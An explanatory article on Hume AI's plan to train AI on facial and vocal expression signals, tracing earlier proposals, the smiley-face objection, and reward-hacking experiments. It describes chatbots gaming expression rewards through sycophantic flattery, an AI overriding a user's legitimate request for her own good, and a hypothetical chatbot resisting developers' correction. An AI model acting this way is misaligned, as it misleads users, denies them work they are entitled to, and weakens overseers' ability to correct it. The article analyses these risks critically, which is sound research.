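# Hume AI's aim of optimizing AI for human well-being using expression signals

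## Emotional expression as a training signal before Hume AI, 2001–2020

Alan Cowen, an emotion scientist, founded Hume AI in 2021. The company makes software that measures emotional expression in voices and faces. It also makes a conversational voice product, the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), which it first announced in March 2024. Cowen aims to train and judge AI systems by their effect on people's emotions and well-being, with much of the feedback coming from voices and faces. He has called long-term optimization for well-being the solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A proposal to reward machines for visible human happiness had already appeared in print in 2001, and the main objection to it followed within about two years.

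Suppose a company runs a chatbot that comments on people's cover letters. One way to improve it is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out, receives a number called the reward after each attempt, and changes to get higher rewards. A common method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters pick the better of two comments on the same letter, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the chatbot trains with those predictions as its reward. A user who laughs, sighs, or types "no, I meant the second paragraph" also reveals something about the chatbot's reply without being asked for a rating, which is called implicit feedback. Much of it takes the form of expression signals, which are measurements of someone's voice, face or wording used as evidence of how they feel.

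The company presumably wants better letters and users who are still glad months later that they asked, and none of these numbers measures that directly. A pleased tone of voice is a measurable proxy that usually accompanies those outcomes. But a chatbot rewarded for pleased voices can increase its reward by praising every letter, even if the letters stay bad. Researchers call this reward hacking. In this example it takes the form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests, which became a well-documented problem in later chatbots. Cowen distinguishes happiness, by which he means positive emotion in the moment, from well-being, which also includes a person's satisfaction with their life on reflection. The flattering chatbot can give users some happiness without improving their well-being.

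### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley-face objection

The 2001 proposal came from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who usually wrote about computer visualization. Hibbard thought it hopeless to govern superintelligent machines with laws like those of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and such machines would be very good at finding loopholes. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested giving machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the finished recognizer into more complex machines, where it would give positive reward when people are happy and negative reward when they are unhappy.

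In the column, Hibbard also wanted machines to learn to predict future happiness and to treat those predictions as rewards, along with measures such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing everything to a single number like average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He offered a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. He also thought it dangerous to build machines that want human company, and proposed rewarding them when people want their company instead. He considered this safer, though it comes close to what would now be called a reward for engagement.

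In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on the SL4 mailing list that a drug that made people euphoric would satisfy such a reward, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that early testing would not reveal the problem, because the machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, which has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world, learn from it that happiness depends on things like family, shelter, freedom and friends and that drug addiction makes people unhappy, and act with the long run in view. As an example, Hibbard wrote that he is moved by the sound of happiness in his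 wife's voice, but it never occurs to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This answer seems to assume what it needs to prove. A planner uses its model of the world to find which actions raise the reward, so if the doll and the tape score as well as the wife, a planner with a good model will find that out too. Hibbard rejects the doll because he cares about his wife, and he listens to her voice to learn how she is.

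The two resumed the argument in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 column as its example of a technical failure. He suggested that a network trained to tell smiling people from frowning people might also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If a superintelligent machine took its goal from such a network, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" He compared this to a possibly apocryphal story about a US Army network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed its test on new photographs but failed when the Pentagon tried it, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

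Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, argued that this scenario contradicts itself, because Yudkowsky's machine is intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley from a human face. In an email of 5 June, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that he had never proposed a network like the Army's tank network, and that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human being. Yudkowsky (2006), writing the next day in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that a galaxy-sized version of the tank network would have given exactly the same result, which looks foolish only to people who know what the programmers intended. He argued that nobody can mark a molecular smiley as a wrong answer while the machine is too weak to make one, and that once it can, the programmers' frowns count for very little against so many tiny smiles.

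The disagreement involves two questions. The first is whether an advanced machine could tell a smiley from a face, and Hibbard was right that it surely could. The second, which Yudkowsky raised, is whether the difference would matter to the machine's behavior if its reward came from a recognizer trained only on ordinary faces. Greater intelligence doesn't settle that question. A recognizer that gave the right answer for anything a superintelligence could show it would solve the smiley problem, but Hibbard had no method for building one. In his 2004 revision, the recognizer never stops learning. People's agreement keeps correcting how it identifies happiness, and recognized happiness in turn rewards the machine's behavior. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, understandably, since agreement is another human signal that a powerful machine could imitate or extract.

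Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal for another reason. By 2008 he had changed the target from visible happiness to "long-term life satisfaction", and in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) he conceded that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face claim an error, but by then a moot one. For a project like Cowen's, the 2012 concession is probably more troubling than the smiley-face scenario. Even a machine that measured satisfaction correctly, and couldn't be fooled by pictures or mannequins, could go wrong, because the easiest way to satisfy people may be to change what they ask for. Even a simple chatbot could do this on a small scale, by getting users so used to compliments that they stopped wanting criticism of their letters.

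### Experiments with faces and conversations

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tested expression signals on a small scale, with webcams and toy tasks. They did so mostly for a practical reason. People who train a program by pressing buttons give plenty of feedback at first and very little later, as Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note in their review of earlier work in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, but their faces keep reacting without effort. Joost Broekens had found earlier, in 2007, that a robot learned faster when a person's facial expressions added to its reward, although the person had to wear nine stickers on their face so that the system could read it. In another earlier study, a group put a robot tutor in preschool classrooms with 34 children for two months and computed its reward from how pleased and engaged the children looked.

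The later experiments tested whether a person's reaction carries usable information about a task, such as whether a drawing is good or whether a robot has just made a mistake. They did not measure lasting well-being.

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. In a pilot with seven people, contentment and amusement correlated with good ratings (0.58 and 0.55), while sadness and a frown of concentration went with poor ones. Then 28 people looked at 334 sketches in front of a webcam. Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers, so the researchers trained one network to predict a viewer's expression from the list and a second to adjust the list towards a better expression. In blind tests, 76 people showed more amusement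 and less sadness when looking at the new sketches than at the original ones. In a separate comparison, 79 people chose the new sketches 2,843 times and the original ones 1,770 times.

That is a solid gain from only 60-odd reactions per kind of drawing, but the signal was messy. Viewers smiled at the idea of a machine drawing or at their own face in the webcam picture, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Their average sadness also rose gradually as they saw more sketches. Jaques and colleagues made a safety claim similar to Hibbard's, that an AI agent motivated by the satisfaction people express will be less likely to act against their interests. The experiment doesn't test this claim, because a network that draws sketches has hardly any means of acting against people's interests.

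Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used human reactions to speed up an agent that already had a well-defined goal. For every action *a* open to it in a situation *s*, their program keeps two estimates. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward it expects from the task itself, and *H*(*s*, *a*) is the approval it expects from a human observer. It picks the action with the highest value of

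α_q *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α_h *H*(*s*, *a*),

where α_q and α_h set how much each estimate counts, and α_h shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Most of the evidence comes from simulated observers in two small grid games, where this method held up better than its rivals when feedback came late, came rarely or stopped altogether. Real faces entered only in a demonstration with a small wheeled robot in a maze. A happy face counted as +1, and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one as −1. The software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time and the robot learned the maze anyway, though the paper does not give the number of people who took part. It matters that α_h fades. Human approval steers the early search, and after that the maze decides what counts as success. Someone who wants to reward a machine for human happiness as such has no maze to fall back on.

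People also change their facial expressions when they know a machine is using them. Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train an agent to play the video game Infinite Mario by pressing keys, while cameras recorded their faces. Visitors who were told that their expressions would count tended to exaggerate them, which made it easier for a model to infer from their faces whether a key press meant approval or disapproval. In a later simulation, an agent could learn from those inferences alone. However, exaggerated expressions are deliberate, which makes them similar to feedback given by pressing a key.

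Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, studied the reactions people give without meaning to teach. Seventeen people watched a cartoon bus drive around a grid, where it earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. They knew only that their pay depended on the bus's earnings and that a camera was recording their reactions for research. Each of the six authors first tried to rank the three events from the faces alone, and only one did significantly better than chance. A neural network trained on facial movements and head motion also beat chance on unseen recordings of the same 17 people.

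Ten new people then watched live while the program updated its estimate of which events were good. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus earned more than it would have by driving at random, and in seven, the program's top estimate at the end would produce the best possible driving. The researchers also adapted the network to rate a robot arm sorting cans for recycling. Using viewers' reactions, it ranked eight of the arm's performances in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

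Facial reactions therefore carry some information about a task, even one the network never trained on. Cui and colleagues could work out what the reactions meant because they knew the true reward at every moment and had tied their observers' pay to it. There is no equivalent moment-by-moment measure of a person's well-being. Their observers also had nothing to do except watch, which is rarely true of people at home. The paper also warns of a misuse that doesn't require superintelligence, in which someone records reactions without consent and uses them to make advertising or political messages more persuasive.

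Unlike a bus on a grid, a chatbot can charm the person whose reaction supplies its reward, because its output goes straight to that person. Reward hacking appeared quickly in this setting. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put chatbots online, collected 14,232 exchanges with users, and trained new chatbots on signs of enjoyment in what the users had typed. They rewarded positive sentiment, long conversations, many words, laughter (measured by counting "ha"s) and similarity in meaning between the user's and the chatbot's messages. They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, as a good listener does. Ninety paid workers then talked to the new chatbots and rated them.

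The version that simply maximized the reward asked a question every turn and padded every reply to the 30-word limit, with lines like "where did you say to me?" To prevent this, the researchers penalized a chatbot for drifting away from ordinary language. Training then maximized

E[*r*(τ)]/*c* − KL(*q* ‖ *p*).

Here *r*(τ) is the reward for a sequence of words τ, and E is its average over the sequences the new chatbot produces. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new chatbot's word probabilities *q* have moved from those of the original chatbot, *p*. The constant *c* sets how much reward offsets a given divergence.

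Chatbots trained with the penalty stayed intelligible and became polite, cheerful and supportive, presumably because users had responded well to that in the stored conversations. They drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the original chatbot did, but users did not rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues report this in a footnote and attribute it to rewards that don't cover everything a good conversation involves. That seems right, and it is the central difficulty with using a proxy as a reward.

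They were more encouraged by a comparison of single signals. A chatbot trained only on the sentiment of users' replies scored 2.47 out of 7 for quality, against 2.14 for one trained on explicit up and down votes, which users cast too rarely to teach it much, and 1.96 for one trained on laughter. All three scores are low, and their margins of error overlap. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) continued the work in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, with 45,179 exchanges and 80 new raters. They removed profanity from the exchanges so that the chatbots would not learn it. Their method got better ratings than an existing technique for learning from stored conversations. The raters had to talk to each chatbot for at least six turns, and even in conversations of that length, the researchers wrote, knowing when a person is satisfied was an unsolved problem.

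## Alan Cowen's argument for optimizing AI for well-being, 2021–2024

The early experiments used people's reactions to improve sketches, robots and small talk. Cowen wants such reactions to help determine the goals of AI systems in general. He made his fullest case for this in December 2023, when Nathan Labenz interviewed him for *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

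### From engagement to well-being

Programs that rank posts or suggest videos learn what people click on, which depends partly on how they feel. When Hume launched, Cowen told VentureBeat that search engines and social media are therefore already forms of "emotion AI", whose developers don't know how they respond to users' emotions. Many of these programs are designed to maximize engagement, such as time spent in an app, so an angry user who keeps scrolling counts as a success. In his 2022 blog post *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Cowen argued that a feed should treat anger as a sign that something is wrong. He expected chatbots to make the problem worse. In *The Ex-Google Scientist Racing to Make AI Care About Human Well-being*, an interview from around the time of GPT-4's release, he imagined an ad-funded chatbot that learns to keep people talking by preying on their depression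 or low self-esteem.

This criticism of engagement is convincing, but it doesn't depend on measuring anyone's face or voice, because a company could drop engagement as a goal and ask its users what they want. Cowen turns to emotion because he thinks it reveals what people want. In Every's 2024 interview *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*, he said that a person's preference is whatever will make them happier, more amused or more awed. Hume AI traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739 that emotions drive choice.

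This is too simple as a theory of preference, because someone who asks a doctor whether a lump is cancer wants the truth, even if it makes them miserable. Cowen's target, well-being, is broader than the slogan. He told Labenz that people value a rich mix of emotions, including love and surprise, so an endless supply of cute cat videos would not be enough. He proposes measuring all of this as well as possible and then optimizing for it. That is risky when the measurement leaves something out, because a system that optimizes hard will tend to sacrifice whatever is missing.

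Cowen next argued that explicit ratings are too scarce. He predicted in the interview that developers would learn that RLHF "doesn't scale". He said that people react constantly when they talk to an AI on video, and that Hume's software could take hundreds of measurements a second from their faces and voices. Hume converts these measurements into tokens, the small units that a language model reads, and mixes them with the words of the conversation. A model trained on the mixture learns which reactions tend to follow which words. Developers can then reward it for words that leave people satisfied rather than frustrated over minutes or hours, or days if the same users come back.

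The contrast with RLHF is less sharp than Cowen suggests, since RLHF's second model also generalizes from a limited number of ratings. Hume's call center tools work similarly. A manager listens to 100 or 200 calls and marks which ones went well, and a model learns to predict those marks and grades the remaining calls. Cowen prefers a manager's judgment to customers' ratings, which are noisy because a customer may be unhappy about something the company can't control or may be "just a jerk". This is sensible for a call center, but the model learns what the manager considers a good call, which may differ from what was good for the customer.

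The last step in Cowen's argument concerns the goals people give an AI. An AI told to make a user's bank account as full as possible by next week might succeed in a way that harms the user. Cowen thinks a human assistant would avoid this because people know what makes other people happy, and he wants an AI to have the same background knowledge. It should predict how each possible step would affect the user's well-being next week, next month and next year, consider other people and animals too, and choose a harmless way to reach the goal. If the goal itself conflicts with well-being, the AI should put well-being first. For the same reason, it would refuse a malicious request and explain whom the request would hurt. Cowen told Labenz that this is "basically the solution to the alignment problem".

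To reach the target Cowen describes, an AI has to predict well-being accurately, and its training has to make it act on that prediction instead of on something that merely accompanies well-being. Cowen mostly discusses prediction, whereas Yudkowsky's smiley-face objection was about the training requirement.

### Emotional affordances and long-term data

Prediction is hard because few datasets follow people for long. Cowen agreed with Labenz that this limits how well anyone can test a model, since the "gold standard" is whether it improves someone's life over years. To work around the shortage, Cowen relies on what he calls emotional affordances. In psychology, an affordance is an action that a situation makes possible, as a chair makes it possible to sit. An emotional affordance is a chance to change how someone feels. A request for help with a cover letter is one, because the AI can improve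 the user's well-being by helping.

Recordings of human conversation contain many such chances, often along with the other person's reaction. Cowen wanted a model to learn from these recordings before release and to keep learning afterward by testing hypotheses about what leads to positive and negative emotions. He hoped it would start out better than any human at recognizing emotional affordances, and would predict effects on well-being better than effects on a bank balance. He saw no reason why it couldn't, because data on people's expressions and states over long periods exist "just as much as the bank account data exists".

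The comparison with a bank account is doubtful. A bank keeps a complete history of an undisputed number, while a recording of a conversation usually stops when the conversation does. It can show that a compliment pleased someone, but not whether they were better off a year later. A model could therefore learn a lot about immediate reactions from existing recordings but little about lasting effects. It could learn more about those after release, but only slowly, and this would mean experimenting on users' emotions, which should at least require their consent.

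Suppose the long-term data did exist. An invented example shows how much they would help. A user shows a chatbot a weak cover letter, and software scores the user's expressions from −1 to 1, once right after the reply and again three months later. An honest reply scores 0.2 now and 0.6 later, because the user fixes the letter and finds a job. A flattering reply scores 0.8 now and −0.3 later, after a string of rejections. The chatbot's reward is

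score now + *w* × score later,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The honest reply earns 0.2 + 0.6*w* and the flattering one earns 0.8 − 0.3*w*, so honesty wins only if *w* is greater than 2/3. At *w* = 0.5, flattery still wins by 0.65 to 0.5. Cowen is right that a longer view can reverse the result, but the later score has to count for a lot.

Suppose the flattered user has become attached to the chatbot. Three months later they are still out of work and their true well-being is −0.3, but they brighten up whenever they talk to it, so the software scores their expressions at +0.3. Even at *w* = 1, flattery now scores 1.1 and honesty 0.8. Honesty would win again if the later score counted more than twice as much as the first, but no weight would be enough if the attached user's expressions scored 0.6 or higher. A longer horizon corrects short-sightedness without correcting a faulty measure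 of well-being. Cowen later warned about sycophancy.

### What an expression can show

How faulty the proxy is depends on what expression signals measure, which psychologists have long disagreed about. Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), each with its own facial expression. Others describe feelings mainly by how pleasant they are and how calm or aroused the person is. Cowen's alternative, semantic space theory, treats emotions as positions in a continuous space and uses large sets of judgments to find how many dimensions it has. In *Semantic Space Theory*, Cowen and his co-authors report more than 20 kinds of emotion, which often blend and have no sharp boundaries. Cowen told Labenz that schadenfreude needs no dimension of its own because a mixture of amusement and contempt describes it.

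To count the dimensions, the researchers look for patterns that different groups of people share. Let *X* and *Y* be two tables of ratings of the same videos, one from an English-language survey and one from a Japanese survey. Each row is a video and each column is an emotion. The method finds a set of weights α on the emotions, with a fixed overall size, that maximizes

Cov(*X*α, *Y*α),

the covariance between the two groups' weighted ratings. This is large when the videos that score high on the pattern in one survey also score high in the other. The method then looks for further patterns independent of the earlier ones, and the researchers keep those that also appear in the ratings of people left out of the calculation. For one collection of 2,185 short videos, this gave 21 dimensions of feeling.

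Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* that the number of emotional dimensions depends heavily on the method. Cowen and the psychologist Dacher Keltner had earlier obtained 27 dimensions from the same videos that gave two of the review's authors three. Cowen and Keltner asked viewers to choose among 34 emotions and kept every statistically reliable dimension, however little it added. The other team used 28 rating scales and kept only the dimensions that explained most of the variation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the longer list may describe the concepts people use for emotions more than the emotions they feel. Cowen's answer, in the interview with Labenz, is that people's choices among emotion words predict nearly all the explainable variation in their ratings on scales, whereas the scales predict only about 20% of the variation in the choices.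 This is a good reason to collect the words, but it doesn't show that they match people's feelings.

Another difficulty is that a model trained on ordinary video learns facts about people along with their expressions. If women in the videos smile more often in certain settings, the model may interpret the same expression differently on a woman than on a man. Hume's researchers tried to prevent this with randomized tasks. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate faces randomly selected from 4,659 photographs. Participants took 423,193 pictures of themselves and rated what each expression meant, using 48 terms for emotions and mental states. About 15 people in each country imitated each photograph, and another 7,957 people rated the imitations.

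The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the average judgment of an original photograph from the imitations alone. Because participants imitated randomly assigned photographs, the network could not use the age, sex or lighting in a picture to predict the judgments and had to rely on facial movement. The researchers found 28 dimensions of expression this way, with strong evidence that 21 were universal. Random assignment is a careful solution to the identity problem, but the claim of universality is less secure because everyone who imitated a photograph had a computer with a webcam. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study of a small foraging society in Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces.

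The best-known review of the evidence casts doubt on whether a face reveals what a person feels. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs et al., 2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and four other scientists examined how often people make the expected face when they feel one of Ekman's six emotions, and how often they make it when they don't. People do smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also express those emotions in many other ways, and they smile and scowl for many other reasons. The reviewers concluded that nobody can "confidently infer happiness from just a smile", and that companies claiming to read emotions have built software that detects facial movements rather than emotions.

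In one experiment described in the review, researchers promised preschool children a gift and then gave them a beautifully wrapped but disappointing one, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. In front of an unfamiliar adult, the children made themselves smile and said thank you, so a system that used their smiles as a reward would learn to give more disappointing gifts.

Cowen and three colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Mapping the Passions*, which argued that testing six emotions and six standard faces does not test everything that expressions can reveal, especially in combination with the voice, the body and the situation. Barrett and colleagues thought their criticism applied equally to studies of other emotions that use similar methods, but they allowed that facial movements might become diagnostic if researchers measured them in many dimensions and in context.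 Both sides therefore want richer measurements, and they disagree mainly about how much the existing ones show.

Five years later, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) published a more direct test, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They recorded 45,231 reactions to the 2,185 videos, which showed events such as births, funerals and practical jokes, and asked viewers to report their feelings. A model's predictions from one American's face had a correlation of only 0.26 with the average feelings Americans reported about a video. For one Japanese viewer's face, the correlation was 0.14. When the researchers averaged the expressions of enough people, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80, respectively. They may be lower in everyday life, because the researchers told viewers to use their faces expressively, after some people in a pilot said they had held back.

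The study also found that a model trained on Americans predicted almost nothing about Japanese viewers' feelings, with a correlation of 0.01. The correlation rose to 0.67 after the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country express themselves.

These results support using expressions to compare two versions of a chatbot across many users. They give much less support for judging how one user feels at one moment, and Cowen and colleagues say that they can't determine how accurately a person's face reveals what that person feels. Reinforcement learning might still work with weak individual readings because it also averages over many conversations, so random errors tend to cancel out. Averaging wouldn't remove errors caused by politeness or attachment, which push the readings in the same direction each time.

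Cowen's main reply to doubts about reading emotions is that Hume doesn't claim to read them. He told Labenz that each label gives the meaning someone would see in an expression viewed in isolation, which may not be the best description in context. Brooks and colleagues likewise write that they studied what faces convey to other people, and did not try to establish what the person making the face felt. In AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, a journalist reports that he said "I love you" to a demo of EVI with as much bile as he could, and it gave him the maximum score for love. Cowen told him that the model had probably never heard the words in that tone, and that Hume aims only to understand people's overt expressions.

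The reply describes the labels fairly, but it concedes a premise the well-being argument needs. If a label records how happy someone looks or sounds to others, a system rewarded by that label learns to make people look or sound happy. Cowen's approach to this problem is to train further models that connect expressions to outcomes, such as whether a speaker says they have been depressed. To do this for well-being, developers would need an independent measure of it, and the obvious one is to ask people about their lives. With a small number of these reports, developers could then use expression signals to estimate well-being in many more conversations, which would be useful. But they would have to keep asking, because the connection between expressions and well-being could change once an AI had learned to elicit the expressions.

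### Who decides when well-being overrides a request

Even with perfect measurements, an AI that puts well-being above its instructions has to decide when to disobey. Cowen's strongest case is a request to harm others. In the interview about GPT-4, he worried that a teenager might one day make a bioweapon at home with a language model's help. An AI that foresees the deaths, refuses and explains why is doing what a decent person would do. It might also catch a dangerous plan in innocent wording that a filter for forbidden topics would miss, and a user with a legitimate purpose can dispute its explanation. But none of this requires reading anyone's face, and protecting other people is already a widely accepted reason to limit what someone can do.

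Overriding a request for the user's own good is harder to justify. Cowen told Labenz that an AI optimized for his well-being would carry out his requests as far as they were consistent with it. A nurse might ask such an AI to help write a resignation letter so that she can work on a novel, and the AI might correctly predict that she will be less happy for years. She may already know this and want to write the novel anyway. A good friend would voice their doubts and then help with the letter, but an AI that followed Cowen's ranking literally would refuse.

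Cowen has a partial answer, because well-being in his sense includes the nurse's own satisfaction with her life, so the final judgment is hers. But she will make that judgment years from now, and the AI has to act on a prediction of it today. The AI could also influence her judgment. If it talked her out of the novel and she became content as a nurse, her contentment wouldn't prove that it was right to interfere. Hibbard gave up his own proposal over a more extreme version of this problem.

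In practice, the company that trains the AI would also have to choose how to measure well-being, how far ahead to look, and how to weigh one person's well-being against another's. Cowen wants the AI to consider everyone, but in these interviews he offers no rule for trade-offs. He told Every that the long-term interests of his business and of humanity are aligned. Hume also requires its customers to follow the guidelines of a nonprofit called the Hume Initiative, but users would still have little say in what counts as their own good.

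Cowen wants an AI to be able to override any objective that conflicts with human well-being, which could also affect its developers. Suppose they decide that a comforting chatbot has become too flattering and try to make it blunter. Users attached to the chatbot would be upset, at least for a while, and a chatbot with a mistaken idea of well-being could treat the correction as harmful and resist it. A safer rule would let an AI refuse to hurt others and warn users about risks to themselves, but leave users free to make their own choices and developers free to correct the AI. This rule would preserve Cowen's case for refusing harmful requests, but it would conflict with his solution to the alignment problem, which requires well-being to override every other objective.

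## What Hume AI built and measured, 2022–2026

Cowen also helped write rules for companies that use Hume's software, and these leave more to the user than he does in his interviews. The rules come from the Hume Initiative, which he ran as executive director while he was Hume's chief executive, according to the podcast episode *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, 2022). They set a demanding standard for showing that a product improves well-being, so it is fair to judge what Hume later built by them.

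### The Hume Initiative's guidelines

An eleven-person ethics committee developed the guidelines. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* lists the members, who include Cowen and Keltner as well as a privacy lawyer and a former research director of Affectiva, an older company that analyzes facial expressions. The Initiative accepts that people often use an app because they enjoy it, but notes that outrage, envy and compulsion also keep them using it.

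The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* include emotional primacy, the principle that developers should "avoid treating human emotion as a means to an end". The concern is that an AI that can observe people's emotional behavior while optimizing for purchases, engagement or habit formation may learn to exploit their emotions. The Initiative therefore doesn't support uses such as "optimising for user engagement", AOL reported in 2024.

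This principle would stop a shopping app from learning to sell things to people when they sound lonely. It does less to stop the chatbot that praises every cover letter, because that chatbot already treats a pleased voice as an end in itself, as the principle asks. As a safeguard, the Initiative says developers should use measurements of users' well-being to decide whether to make people laugh more or less often. Under its consent principle, people are the best judges of whether a technology serves their well-being, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that overrides a nurse's request for her own good.

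The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* treats positive expressions as a day-to-day proxy for well-being that developers can collect often and without interrupting anyone, but it recommends combining them with people's own reports. It advises developers to measure users' emotions in the days or weeks after they use an app, if possible, and to consider asking about life satisfaction from time to time. The Initiative trusts satisfaction with a product much less, and gives tobacco as an example. It also recommends running experiments before release, such as A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions, because observation alone can't show that the product caused a change.

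Recommended monitoring increases with an app's risk and number of users. Any app that people use for more than an hour a day on average counts as high-risk and faces stricter checks, though many companies treat long sessions as a success. Even a low-risk app with over a million daily users should track at least two measures in 2,000 randomly chosen users every day and publish anonymized results. With 100 to 1,000 daily users, tracking one measure in 20 people a week is enough.

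These numbers determine how small an effect a developer could notice. If an A/B test measures *n* users in each group once, and σ is the standard deviation of their well-being scores, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ√(2/*n*).

The standard error of the difference is about 0.32 standard deviations for 20 users and 0.032 for 2,000. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance, so the small test could detect only an effect of more than 0.6 standard deviations, which would be unusually large for an app. The large test could detect an effect a tenth that size.

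It is less clear how firmly the guidelines bind Hume's customers. According to Hume AI's *Use case guidelines*, all commercial applications must follow them, and Cowen said in *Hume AI’s Enterprise Playbook* that the terms of use required this. He told AOL that Hume allowed only uses on the Initiative's supported list. In 2024, a Hume product manager assured the developer who wrote *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* that the company vetted all usage.

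However, Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) mentions neither the Initiative nor engagement. The license restrictions and the list of prohibited conduct in Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) don't mention the Initiative either, but they forbid customers to publish benchmarks or performance information about the service. This ban makes outside checks harder and fits poorly with the Initiative's principle that claims about empathic AI deserve particularly rigorous scrutiny.

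### Measurements and predictions, 2023–2024

Hume's early system started with models that measure expression. They score facial movements and speech on 48 dimensions each, and the emotional tone of a transcript on 53, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies. The AOL journalist's bitter "I love you", for example, scored 0.642 for adoration and 0.601 for romance. According to VentureBeat's *Who needs GPT-4o Voice Mode?*, Hume built its voice model from recordings in several cultures, matched with self-reported emotions.

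The next step was to train a language model on the mixture of words and expression tokens that Cowen described to Labenz. A training sequence might contain a chatbot's advice to shorten a cover letter, then tokens for the user's disappointed tone, then the user's answer. A simple way to write down a reward based on such a model, as an illustration and not as Hume's own formula, is to score a possible reply *y* in a conversation *c* as

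*R*(*y*) = Σ *p*(*e* | *c*, *y*) *v*(*e*),

where the sum runs over possible reactions *e*. The model's estimate of how likely each reaction is gives *p*, and *v* is the value developers place on that reaction. Recordings can supply the probabilities, but someone has to choose the values. A developer who gives a pleased tone the highest value has chosen happiness over well-being before training begins.

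Hume AI's developer documentation suggests a simpler use of the scores, converting them into text for an ordinary language model, so that a note like "the user sounds hesitant" could accompany the user's words. Customers could also train a model to predict their own labels, as in Hume's call center tools.

Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* gives three results for such models. Adding expression to language made the error rate 2.4 times lower (a reduction of about 58%) for depressed mood in video bloggers and 36% lower for toxic speech among gamers. For the quality of customer support calls, a model that used the voice made 2.8 times fewer errors (a reduction of about 64%) than one that used language alone. Hume doesn't give the number of recordings or the error rates themselves, so the first reduction could be from 24 errors in 100 to 10, or from 12 to 5.

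The figures suggest that voices and faces carry information that a transcript lacks, which supports the predictive part of Cowen's argument. But of the three labels, only depressed mood is close to well-being. The other two are judgments about what someone said and how well a call went. Even a perfect detector of depressed mood would show only how a person is doing, so a developer would still need an experiment to find out whether a chatbot had helped.

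On the same product page, Hume AI went further and wrote that EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". This presents Cowen's argument as a working feature, but Hume gave no training method, definition of the reward or results with the claim. It also didn't say whether EVI learned from each conversation as it happened or from pooled recordings, or how long after a reply a reaction still counted.

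Customers' results don't establish whether Hume's products improve well-being. Contrary Research reports that Vonova, which built support agents with EVI, resolved 20% more cases, and that hpy, which makes software for therapists, increased patients' follow-through on therapeutic tasks by 70%. The second figure may reflect real improvement in patients' lives, but it measures only completed tasks. Hume does not appear to have published a study of whether EVI users are happier or more satisfied with their lives months later.

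The European Union restricted what customers could do with such measurements. Article 5 of its AI Act, approved in May 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to AOL, the law still allows systems in these settings to identify an expression, but not to infer the person's emotional state from it. A call center manager could arguably discipline an employee because software labels their voice grumpy, as long as nobody infers that they are grumpy. Andrew McStay, who directs the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University, objected that companies could still make decisions that affect people without explicitly inferring their emotions.

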